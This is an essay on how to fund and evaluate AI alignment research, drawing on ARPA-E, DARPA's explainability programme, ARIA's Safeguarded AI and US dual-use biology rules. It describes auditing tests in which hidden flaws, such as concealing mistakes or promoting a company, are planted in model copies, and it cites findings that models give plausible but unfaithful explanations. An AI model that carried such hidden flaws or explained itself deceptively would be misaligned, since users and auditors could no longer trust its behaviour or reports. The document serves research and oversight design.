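By August 2026, ARPA-E had given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 new companies (Hiar, 2026, *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*). An alignment funder could not measure success by counting new companies, since some of them might sell more capable AI. The National Academies' *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, which summarizes a new evaluation, has a more useful idea. It recommends that the agency communicate what it learned from projects that missed their milestones. In alignment, a well-documented failure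 to find a flaw would show auditors which tools not to trust.

Quarterly reviews can catch drift, but they do little about displacement, because a company that would have done the work anyway will meet its milestones easily and get green ratings. ARPA-E makes most recipients pay part of the cost, typically 5% to 20%, and half under some agreements. Paying a share shows that a company wants the work, but such a company is also more likely to have paid for it without help.

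### Narrow goals in wartime medicine

ARPA-E is too young to show where the results of a managed programme end up after several decades, but the US Committee on Medical Research, which directed medical research during the Second World War, is old enough. Sampat's *Taking Stock* describes how the committee set priorities with the military and coordinated the people working on them. The committee paid for whatever a goal required, including clinical trials and manufacturing.

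The committee's programme led to the mass production of penicillin, and to new blood substitutes and malaria treatments. These advances helped the Allies win the war and shaped medical research and drug development for decades. Tight management therefore helped researchers reach narrow goals but did not confine the results to those goals. Funders can use milestones to specify what a team delivers, but not to control who uses the results 20 years later.

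Vannevar Bush, who led the wider research effort, emphasized that wartime researchers also drew on a large stock of earlier basic science. When the NIH took over 46 of the committee's contracts after the war, it promised scientists freedom from this kind of control. Cassius Van Slyke, the first head of its grants programme, argued that wartime researchers had often had to ignore "promising bypaths", and that these often lead to more important findings. A young field such as alignment may have more unexplored bypaths and less accumulated knowledge than medicine had in 1941.

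### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA ran the closest American precedent for a managed interpretability programme from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme aimed to create AI systems whose decisions end users could understand and appropriately trust. Gunning (2017) writes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a user should be able to tell why a system did something, when it would fail and how to correct an error.

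*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the briefing for applicants, divided the work between building systems that can explain themselves and studying the psychology of explanation. It also set two kinds of test problem. In data analysis, a system might pick out items in images or video for an analyst to check. In autonomy, it might control a simulated vehicle, and the user would have to decide when to rely on it.

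DARPA wanted explanations to be judged by their effects on users, rather than by engineers looking at the model. It wanted to know whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, did their own task better, trusted the system to the right degree and could correct it. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, since a user may like an explanation that teaches them nothing.

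A study from one of the funded teams, at Oregon State University, shows how demanding such tests can be. In "Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals" (2019), 124 people who were not AI experts watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw a heat map of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent, some saw bars showing which rewards it expected from each choice, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. A milestone that asked for a working heat map would have been met, even though the heat map alone did not clearly improve people's understanding.

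Some of these measures work poorly for today's language models. DARPA wrote its test problems in 2016, a year before researchers introduced the transformer. The systems of the time classified images or played games, and engineers had to add explanations to them. A language model can produce a fluent explanation on request, and users may well be satisfied with a false one. In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. Models became more likely to choose A and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern.

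Predicting a model's behaviour and correcting its errors are still good tests, because a persuasive but false explanation does not help with either. But they require the tester to know the right answer, and nobody has a complete list of a modern language model's flaws to check an auditor's findings against.

### How AI progress overtook Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme shows how quickly a plan for AI research can go out of date. It began in 2024 with £59 million. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed to build a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only after proving that it was safe enough:

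1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the setting, such as a power grid.
2. They state how much risk is acceptable. In Dalrymple's example,

P(someone comes to harm who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

3. An AI system trains a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit.
4. A simple program, itself mathematically verified, checks the proof. If it is valid, the controller can run.

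Ordinary safety tests cover only the situations testers try, whereas a proof would cover every situation in the mathematical model. Its guarantee would apply to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas. One would build the mathematical language and software, another would train AI systems to write models and find proofs, and the last would apply the method to systems such as power grids. Researchers would publish the mathematical tools openly but do the machine-learning work in a secure facility, because success in that work would also make AI easier to misuse.

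ARIA approached the machine-learning area cautiously. Its first call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £1 million to up to five teams to spend three and a half months planning, and ARIA warned that it might choose none of them for the main award. The second call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered a single non-profit organization £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget. Applicants had to propose numerical measures, establish a baseline using off-the-shelf tools, and forecast how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI as well as their own work.

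That forecast is well worth asking for. If a team expects to raise a score from 20% to 80%, but expects new commercial models to reach 70% without the team's work, the grant pays for 10 points of progress, not 60.

ARIA never made the £18 million award. Dalrymple gives the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The leading models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities ARIA planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

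In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who had taken over as programme director, reports that the £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead, and that the world had become less likely to agree in time to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. ARIA also cancelled a planned round of funding for uses such as power grids and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA acknowledges that AI progress had falsified one of the original hypotheses, that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. Under ARIA's newest call, *Safeguarded AI*, teams work in eight-week sprints while a separate partner attacks the software they produce.

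This is the best argument for giving an alignment programme a manager with real authority. In terms of the earlier formula, ARIA decided that q, the chance that companies would do the work anyway, had risen too far. A conventional two-year grant awarded a few months earlier would have kept paying. Stopping still had a downside, because several teams had spent months preparing proposals for an award that no longer existed. All the evidence that ARIA was right comes from ARIA. An outside evaluator could test the decision by checking at the end of 2027 whether commercial models can do what the £18 million was supposed to achieve.

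The same authority can move a whole programme off its original topic. Much of the new cybersecurity work belongs in the category for projects that use AI to make something else safer, though some of it, such as tools that help people supervise large groups of AI agents, remains close to alignment. ARIA may well have made the right choice, but a government that still counts all £59 million as alignment funding would overstate its total.

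The dual-use plan also turned out differently. The secure facility never opened, and ARIA now expects AI companies to use the open tools to improve their models' formal reasoning. Dalrymple calls this a win-win because better reasoning would make the tools more useful, and a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than an ordinary test. Both points are plausible, but the 2024 plan treated the mathematical tools as the part that was safe to share, and by late 2025 they had a clear use in training more capable models. A funder should therefore repeat its dual-use assessment during a programme.

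### Milestones for the £1 million feature tool

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what an audit should find, as in the audit by Marks and colleagues. Later experiments used larger collections of planted flaws, and some used AI agents as auditors, though the agents often missed the flaw. In some settings, clever prompting worked better than tools that examine a model's internals, so a funder needs to compare any new tool with simple methods.

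Suppose the grant lasts 24 months. At the start, the funder chooses one openly available language model and keeps that version fixed. An independent team copies it and gives most of the copies one hidden flaw each, such as recommending a particular company's products or concealing its own mistakes. The team retrains the remaining copies harmlessly, so that the laboratory can't score well by reporting a flaw in every copy.

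The laboratory gets eight working hours with each copy. A baseline team gets the same hours and access, but uses only free tools and prompting. Two graders compare each team's description of a flaw with the sealed answer, without knowing which team wrote it. The thresholds here are illustrative:

| Month | Test | Passing result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The laboratory and funder agree the procedure | £250,000 |
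| 6 | 8 practice copies | Find 4 flaws | £200,000 |
| 12 | 20 flawed and 5 harmless copies | Find 10 flaws, at least 4 more than the baseline team, with at most 1 false alarm | £200,000 |
| 18 | 40 flawed and 10 harmless copies | Find 24 flaws, at least 10 more than the baseline team, with at most 2 false alarms | £150,000 |
| Throughout | Search for real flaws in ordinary models | No target | £200,000 |

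In the last row, a separate team gets a fixed budget for the open-ended search, so that the milestones don't draw effort away from it.

The tests need this many copies because luck matters in small ones. Suppose that at month 18 the laboratory finds 24 flaws and the baseline team finds 14, and that 10 of these are the same. The laboratory then found 14 that the baseline team missed, and the baseline team found 4 that the laboratory missed. If the tool made no difference, each of those 18 flaws would be like a coin toss. The chance of the laboratory winning at least 14 of them would be

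[C(18,14) + C(18,15) + C(18,16) + C(18,17) + C(18,18)] / 2^18 ≈ 1.5%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. At month 12, a laboratory might find 12 flaws and the baseline team 7, with 5 in common. The same calculation gives 9%. The earlier test is therefore good enough for deciding whether to continue, but not for announcing that the tool works.

The funder also needs to know whether the tool could make models more capable. The audit cannot show this, because searching for flaws does not change the model or its general benchmark scores. An independent team could instead train two more copies with the same data and computing power, using the tool to guide the training of only one, and compare their average scores on five general benchmarks. If each benchmark has 1,000 questions and the copies answer about 70% correctly, the standard error of the difference is roughly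 0.9 percentage points. A gain of 2 points or more would justify repeating the training to rule out luck.

A laboratory should not lose money over a confirmed gain, because that would give the laboratory a reason to make the tool hard to use in training. The gain should prompt a discussion of how soon companies would find the method themselves and whether to delay publishing that part.

The stop rule can allow for recovery, as ARPA-E's managers did. If the laboratory fails at month 12, it explains why in writing and receives £50,000 to keep its staff for three months. It then takes a new test with fresh copies. If it fails again, the grant ends. By then the funder has spent £625,000, including funding for 15 months of the open-ended search, and keeps the remaining £375,000.

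A separate rule covers what happened to ARIA. If the baseline team finds three-quarters of the flaws with free tools, the funder stops paying for the new tool, even if the laboratory is doing well. The money can then go toward finding flaws that free tools still miss.

Testing one grant this way would cost £200,000, a fifth of the grant. This assumes that making the copies costs £80,000 and that each of the two teams spends £60,000 auditing the 75 copies in the two main tests, at £100 an hour. Five laboratories that took the tests at the same time could share the copies and the baseline team, which would reduce the cost to about £88,000 per grant, most of it for the laboratory's own auditing time.

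### Where these milestones could fail

Laboratories might learn how the independent team plants flaws rather than how to find flaws in general. One protection is to include kinds of flaw in the final test that were absent from the practice tests. Suppose 10 of the 40 flaws are unfamiliar, and the laboratory finds 23 of the 30 familiar flaws but only 1 of the others. It reaches the threshold of 24 even though its tool missed nearly all the unfamiliar flaws. The funder should therefore also require the laboratory to find, say, 4 of the 10 unfamiliar flaws. It should also pay the baseline team a bonus for each flaw that team finds, since the tool would look better than it is if the team made little effort.

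Planted flaws may also be too easy to find. Researchers have shown that retraining a model on a narrow topic can leave traces in its activations, even when the model processes unrelated text. A tool could detect those traces and still miss a flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training. Mixing ordinary text into the retraining makes the traces fainter, but no planted flaw is a perfect substitute for a natural one. That is another reason to protect the budget for searching ordinary models.

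The targets could become outdated well before month 18. A fixed model makes results comparable over time, but by the end of the grant it will be far behind the models that auditors care about. The funder could build half of the final copies from a recent model and report the two halves separately. Measuring the tool against a current baseline also helps. If new AI auditing agents raise the baseline from 14 flaws to 26, a laboratory that finds 30 exceeds the fixed target of 24 but has found only four more than the current baseline.

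Some targets will need to change. ARPA-E's experience suggests that the manager should record the old target, the new one, the date and the reason for every change. ARPA-E kept no full record of this kind, so evaluators could not tell whether managers were learning from results or just making targets easier to meet.

Milestones can also reward tools that are ready to sell. An eight-hour limit favours fast, convenient software, which companies also want. The funder can reduce this pressure by allowing generous time and giving no credit for low running costs, a polished interface or commercial partners. It should also be cautious about requiring outside investment. ARIA required applicants for the £18 million award to find at least £3.6 million elsewhere, and a similar rule for alignment grants would favour projects with paying customers. The National Academies warned that milestones about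 attracting investment could burden early-stage projects even at ARPA-E, which wants its inventions to reach the market.

Theoretical work may have nothing to measure by month 12. Azoulay and colleagues think the managed model needs goals with measurable progress, and they doubt that it would suit the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the human brain. It is often just as hard to measure how well researchers understand what a language model computes.

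ARIA originally planned to manage theory more loosely. Researchers would start with one or two problems and could change them every quarter or even every month. Dalrymple planned to judge them mainly by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review. The flexibility lets theorists follow a surprising result, but a small group of funded colleagues can easily inflate the measure of reuse by citing each other. With a simple count of reuse, a theorem would also score well if a company used it to train stronger models.

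For theoretical research, a fixed grant with a yearly review by outside specialists is probably better than a schedule of milestone payments. The reviewers can ask who has used the work and for what. A proof that an approach cannot work should count as a result, and reviewers should recommend ending the grant only if the researchers can't explain what they have learned.

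## What the record of dual-use review in biology shows

Milestones do little to control how other people use a project's results. Public funders have tried hardest to control later uses in biology, where one experiment could in principle help someone start an epidemic. In 2012, two teams with US government funding published experiments in which they altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. The results indicated which mutations might let the virus spread easily between people, and also gave anyone who wanted such a virus some idea of how to make it.

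### Fourteen years of changing rules

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, and the US government has repeatedly changed how it identifies the research that could cause harm.

| Step | What it covered | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 policies on "dual use research of concern" | Certain types of experiment on listed agents and toxins | The researcher flagged the work, the institution assessed it, and the funder approved a plan to reduce the risk |
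| 2014 pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | The government stopped funding it |
| 2017 framework of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | The funder referred the project, and a department group gave non-binding advice |
| 2024 policy | Both kinds of work, under one set of rules | An executive order overtook it before it was due to start |
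| May 2025 executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | Agencies suspended funding until a new policy was ready |
| July 2026 policy | Seven types of outcome, if they could seriously harm society | The government bans funding for clear cases, and a single outside body reviews possible ones |

The 2024 policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had spent months preparing for it. President Trump signed the executive order on 5 May. In its *Implementation Update* two days later, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that nobody yet knew whether the old distinctions between types of risky research would survive.

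The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), more than 14 months later. It gave agencies 90 days to set up the outside review body and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. Both deadlines had passed by early December 2026, with no public sign of the review body or the guidance. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency had already flagged stay on hold until it sets its own requirements. Some researchers have therefore waited since June 2025, when NIH suspended their funding, to learn whether they may continue.

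Congress may change the system again. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a Senate committee sent to the full chamber in September 2025, would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

### How many projects reached full review

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) counted only three projects that had reached full review under the 2017 framework by September 2022, all involving influenza. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and paused in 2014. Reviewers cleared them to continue in 2018, more than three years after the pause began. Reviewers would have accepted the third project with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that involved no enhanced pathogen.

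By July 2025 the total had reached four projects, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers changed three of the projects or removed parts of them, and NIH did not fund the fourth. So the review affected every project that went through it.

It is much harder to say whether four was the right number. During roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved agents on the dual-use list. The comparison shows how selective the referrals were, although most work on a listed agent doesn't enhance it. Perhaps hardly anyone proposed dangerous enhancements, perhaps funders failed to refer some of them, or perhaps the rules deterred people. NIH's infectious disease institute let researchers whose work it flagged remove the risky part instead of going to full review. If many did, the framework prevented more risky work than the official count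 reflects, but nobody has published the number.

In 2023, GAO mainly criticized the trigger for referral. Funders had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS set no standard for what that meant. One expert told GAO that some people could read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". NIH officials considered the criteria clear, but NIH's own infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

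HHS also kept the review group's membership secret, partly because officials had received threats. GAO couldn't establish whether the reviewers had the right expertise, and outsiders couldn't learn how the group applied its criteria. As of December 2025, HHS had still not acted on these recommendations.

The 2026 policy defines "has the potential" better. A project meets that test if experts would expect it to produce a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy is less clear about what harm the outcome must cause, which could range from overwhelmed hospitals to trade losses in agriculture. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the HHS preparedness agency, presents the new policy as one clear standard that replaces several "complex and subjective"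 ones. Many scientists disagree, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will complicate matters.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects to the breadth of the categories. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues for spending on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. ASM represents the scientists whom the rules restrict, so its objection is predictable, but the dates alone show that the uncertainty is real. Nobody seems to have measured how much useful research the delays have prevented.

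The benefits of review are just as hard to measure, because the record shows how reviewers behaved but not whether review made the world safer. None of the literature GAO examined identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, although some of it raised the possibility for COVID-19. Experts split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses.

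### A list of agents or a test of effects

A list of controlled pathogens is easy to apply because a researcher knows whether the freezer contains Ebola virus, and an auditor can check. But lists become outdated, and adding to them has side effects. When SARS-CoV-2 appeared, officials hesitated to put it on the government's main list because hospitals and testing laboratories would have faced inspections and extra reporting during a pandemic. The law let officials waive those requirements for at most 60 days.

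A test of effects can cover a new virus immediately, but applying it requires more judgement. The 2026 policy moved toward such a test, and most complaints about vagueness follow from that choice.

AI has no agreed list of dangerous results, and a list of topics would work badly, because safety and capabilities research share so many topics. An alignment funder could list effects instead. For example, a project might need a closer look before release if its results would:

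- cut the cost of training or running a model by more than 10%;
- raise average scores on general benchmarks by more than 2 percentage points;
- provide an automatic reward that developers could use in many kinds of training;
- make it easier to remove the safeguards from an existing model.

These thresholds are illustrative, and a funder would need to revise them at least once a year, but they would be easier to apply than a general question about whether the work could advance capabilities. The last item covers methods of attack, which are the closest equivalent to dangerous biology, while the others cover useful improvements that an alignment funder does not want to pay for.

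How strict the rules are should depend on how likely and how severe the harm is. Biology reviewers worry about unlikely events that could kill millions of people, so banning a single experiment can be reasonable. The typical spillover from alignment research is much more likely and much less harmful. Banning all alignment research that might advance capabilities would block a great deal of safety work and only slightly delay those capabilities.

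### Who raises the alarm

Researchers understand their own work best but have the most to lose by flagging it. Funders are less directly affected, though they also want promising projects to go ahead. The 2017 framework relied on funders to flag projects, and the department group could review only what they sent.

Under the 2026 policy, researchers state in writing whether their project could fall under the rules, their institution certifies the statement, and the funder checks it. An outside body may then audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year. If one of these is false, the researcher or institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

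A 25% audit works well for a large agency but poorly for a small alignment programme. Suppose 50 grant recipients state that their work raises no concerns, and five of them are wrong. An audit of 12 randomly chosen statements has about a 76% chance of including at least one of the five:

1 − C(38,5) / C(50,5) ≈ 0.76

On average, though, it would include only 1.2 of them. The audit would probably reveal a problem but leave most of it undiscovered. A funder with 60 awards can have an outside specialist read every statement.

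Penalties don't transfer well either. A five-year ban makes sense for hiding work with a dangerous virus, but alignment researchers often can't tell how useful a result will be for capabilities. A severe penalty for guessing wrong would lead them to flag everything or apply elsewhere. A funder should punish deliberate concealment but not honest mistakes.

### Before the award or before publication

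A project is easy to change before it is funded. The researchers in the third case under the 2017 framework could choose a safer method because they had not started the work.

The ferret experiments show that reviewers who see only finished work can do little except let it be published or try to suppress it. In December 2011, a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out important details. By then the viruses existed, and one team had already described its results at a conference. The board changed its mind a few months later after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers were published with their methods.

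Early review has the opposite weakness, because it covers only what the applicants expect. For example, it would have missed that induction heads are useful to people designing new architectures. The 2026 policy therefore makes biologists reassess their work throughout a project. If the work may have crossed into the prohibited category, they must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours.

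An alignment funder needs to check research early and again before release, but it rarely needs to stop the work. An unpublished training method does little harm unless somebody steals it. The funder could let the experiments continue but ask the team to report the finding and hold back the code while reviewers look at it.

The definition of release also has to cover more than journal publication, because a machine-learning team may post its code, give a talk and share a draft months before a journal accepts the paper. Nobody can take back a method once it is public. An engineer can copy a code file in seconds, whereas someone who reads about an enhanced virus still needs materials, skill and a suitable laboratory to make it.

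### Rules that follow public money

American rules on risky biology research mostly bind people who receive federal money. The 2026 policy extends the rules somewhat. A university that takes federal life-science funding must assess all its life-science research against the policy's definitions, including privately funded work, and report anything risky to its main federal funder each year. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to do the same, though not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding.

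Alignment funders could copy the reporting duty by requiring university departments that receive grants to disclose related projects that AI companies pay for. This would help funders notice displacement as well as leaks. But funders have little leverage over AI companies, which can carry on without alignment grants, much as privately funded stem-cell researchers carried on without public money.

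Strict conditions could backfire. A researcher who can't publish a training method under a public grant may take it to an AI company, where it would advance capabilities without outside review.

The 2026 policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country or organization of concern takes part. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the agent. This boundary works in biology because making the agent is a physical step that can be controlled, and most alignment research has no equivalent.

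### What current alignment grants require

The UK's Alignment Project has no separate dual-use review in its published rules. In its application guidance, UK AISI asks applicants to consider risks under the heading of feasibility, which seems to mean risks to completing the project. It also asks how they will share their findings, so wide distribution counts in their favour. The guidance does not require a statement about capabilities or a check before publication. Each winner signs a funding agreement containing the detailed terms, which could add such requirements.

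AISI normally pays each month for completed work, on the basis of milestone reports. Each project also has a research sponsor at the institute and ends with a final report. Adding a review question to these existing reports would be much cheaper than creating a new review system.

For-profit applicants face additional terms that depend on the funding partners, so the programme can also vary its conditions by type of recipient.

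### A short risk statement

A funder could ask every shortlisted applicant for one page on how the results might advance capabilities, who else is working on the idea, and what the team would do if the work proved more useful for training than expected. The funder would then have written estimates of p, s and q for the marginal-effect test.

If 101 shortlisted teams each spend three hours on the statement, and two reviewers spend half an hour each reading every team's statement, the total is about 400 hours. At £100 an hour, that costs roughly £40,000, or 0.15% of a £27 million programme.

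The bigger problem is that people may treat the page as a formality. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and it replaced the requirement with a checklist the following year. Applicants also have a reason to understate the risk if they think an honest answer will lose them the grant. The funder can reduce that pressure by promising not to reject a project because of the statement alone, and by scoring the quality of the plan instead of the size of the risk.

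Old statements would also be valuable as data. After three years, the funder could compare applicants' predictions with what companies used. No alignment programme seems to have such a record, and it would help replace the hypothetical numbers that reviewers now have to rely on.

### Review at set points

The project's sponsor could ask about effects on capabilities at each major milestone and before the first public release of a paper, model or code. Most answers would take minutes to check, and specialists would review only the cases that met one of the listed triggers.

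Most flagged cases would probably be false alarms. Suppose 60 projects produce 180 releases, four of which would noticeably advance capabilities. If the first check catches three of those four and wrongly flags 5% of the others, specialists would receive about 12 cases, and about nine of them would be false alarms. At half an hour for each first check and 12 hours for each full review, the work would take about 234 hours. That is manageable, but nine teams would be delayed by reviews they didn't need.

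The length of the wait matters more than the reviewers' fees. Under the 2026 biology policy, the outside body should finish its review within 90 days "to the extent practicable". Some Alignment Project grants last six months, so a 90-day review would take up half the project, and a team could easily miss a conference deadline. An alignment funder could promise an answer within ten working days and let the team publish if none comes. This carries some risk when reviewers are busy, but it prevents the open-ended delays that biologists have faced.

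The funder should also publish how many cases it reviewed and what it decided, which GAO has repeatedly asked HHS to do. It can leave out the technical details.

### Staged or restricted publication

If reviewers confirm a serious concern, the team could publish its safety finding but withhold the training recipe. A government institute such as AISI could share the full version with vetted safety researchers and auditors, then release it on a fixed date unless somebody makes a new case for waiting. Guest and colleagues name AISI and the Frontier Model Forum as possible channels, but the forum is less suitable for keeping ideas from AI companies because AI companies founded it.

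Delaying publication of a method reduces the head start it gives companies. If they would discover the method themselves in six months, publishing it today puts them six months ahead, and waiting three months halves that. A delay of six months or more removes the benefit to companies, but it also holds up anyone outside the trusted circle who wants to use the method for safety. The case for delay is strongest when the trusted researchers can use the extra time, for example to repair a weakness before attackers learn of it. Computer security researchers already give software companies a similar period to fix flaws.

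A method also becomes harder to keep secret as more people have access to it. If each person with access has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 10 people and 64% with 50. A smaller group is less likely to leak the method but includes fewer people who could find mistakes.

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 gives some idea of how long such a delay can last. The company announced it in February 2019 but withheld the largest version because of possible misuse. Two recent graduates released their own version of similar size that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. The delay had some value because it gave people a few months to study smaller versions, but it didn't prevent outsiders from building a similar model.

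The loss of replication is probably the most serious harm from restricting papers. Outside researchers could correct a wrong explanation of why model editing worked because the method was public. If the paper had been restricted, auditors might have relied on that explanation for much longer.

Restricted access also gives insiders an advantage. They can build on the result, win the next grant and advise the government about it, while a researcher at a less well-known university doesn't know that it exists. Giving access to safety staff at AI companies is awkward because they can apply a finding to the most advanced models, but their colleagues train those models. A funder could rotate some of the places and reserve others for people outside the usual institutions, though giving more people access would make leaks more likely.

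Universities and funders often have open-access rules, and public research agencies in Britain and the United States now expect papers to be free to read as soon as a journal publishes them. These rules usually cover access to published papers and don't require anyone to publish, so a short delay before submission need not break them. A longer delay is harder to reconcile with duties to share data and code, or with a doctoral student's need to publish a thesis.

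Publication limits can also cause problems for American universities under export rules, which generally exempt research meant for open publication. A laboratory that accepts a funder's limits on what it may publish can lose the exemption, and could then need a licence to share some kinds of technology with its own foreign students. A funder should therefore get legal advice before putting a publication veto into a standard grant agreement.

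For ordinary capability spillover, these drawbacks will usually outweigh the benefit of a delay that may last only a few months. Restriction makes more sense for a working attack on deployed models, or for a rare result that reviewers expect to advance capabilities a lot and that nobody else is close to finding.

### Conditions on ownership and use

A funder could let a laboratory keep ownership of its results but license them only for testing and oversight. This restriction would be hard to enforce. Copyright protects the laboratory's code but not the idea behind it, so a company can read the paper and write its own version. A patent could cover the method, but it would take years to obtain, and the laboratory would rarely be able to see whether a company had used the method in a private training run.

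Conditions on the recipient's own behaviour are easier to check. The grant agreement could forbid the laboratory from selling exclusive rights or giving early access to any one company. Companies could still use the result, but the grant would not give one of them a head start. The funder could withhold the last monthly payment until the laboratory confirmed that it had complied.

These conditions would discourage some good applicants. A start-up may need exclusive rights to attract investors, and a university may depend on company contracts to pay its staff. Companies that contribute to the programme may expect something in return. The funder could allow exceptions if it publishes them, so that rival laboratories and auditors can see who received early access and on what terms.
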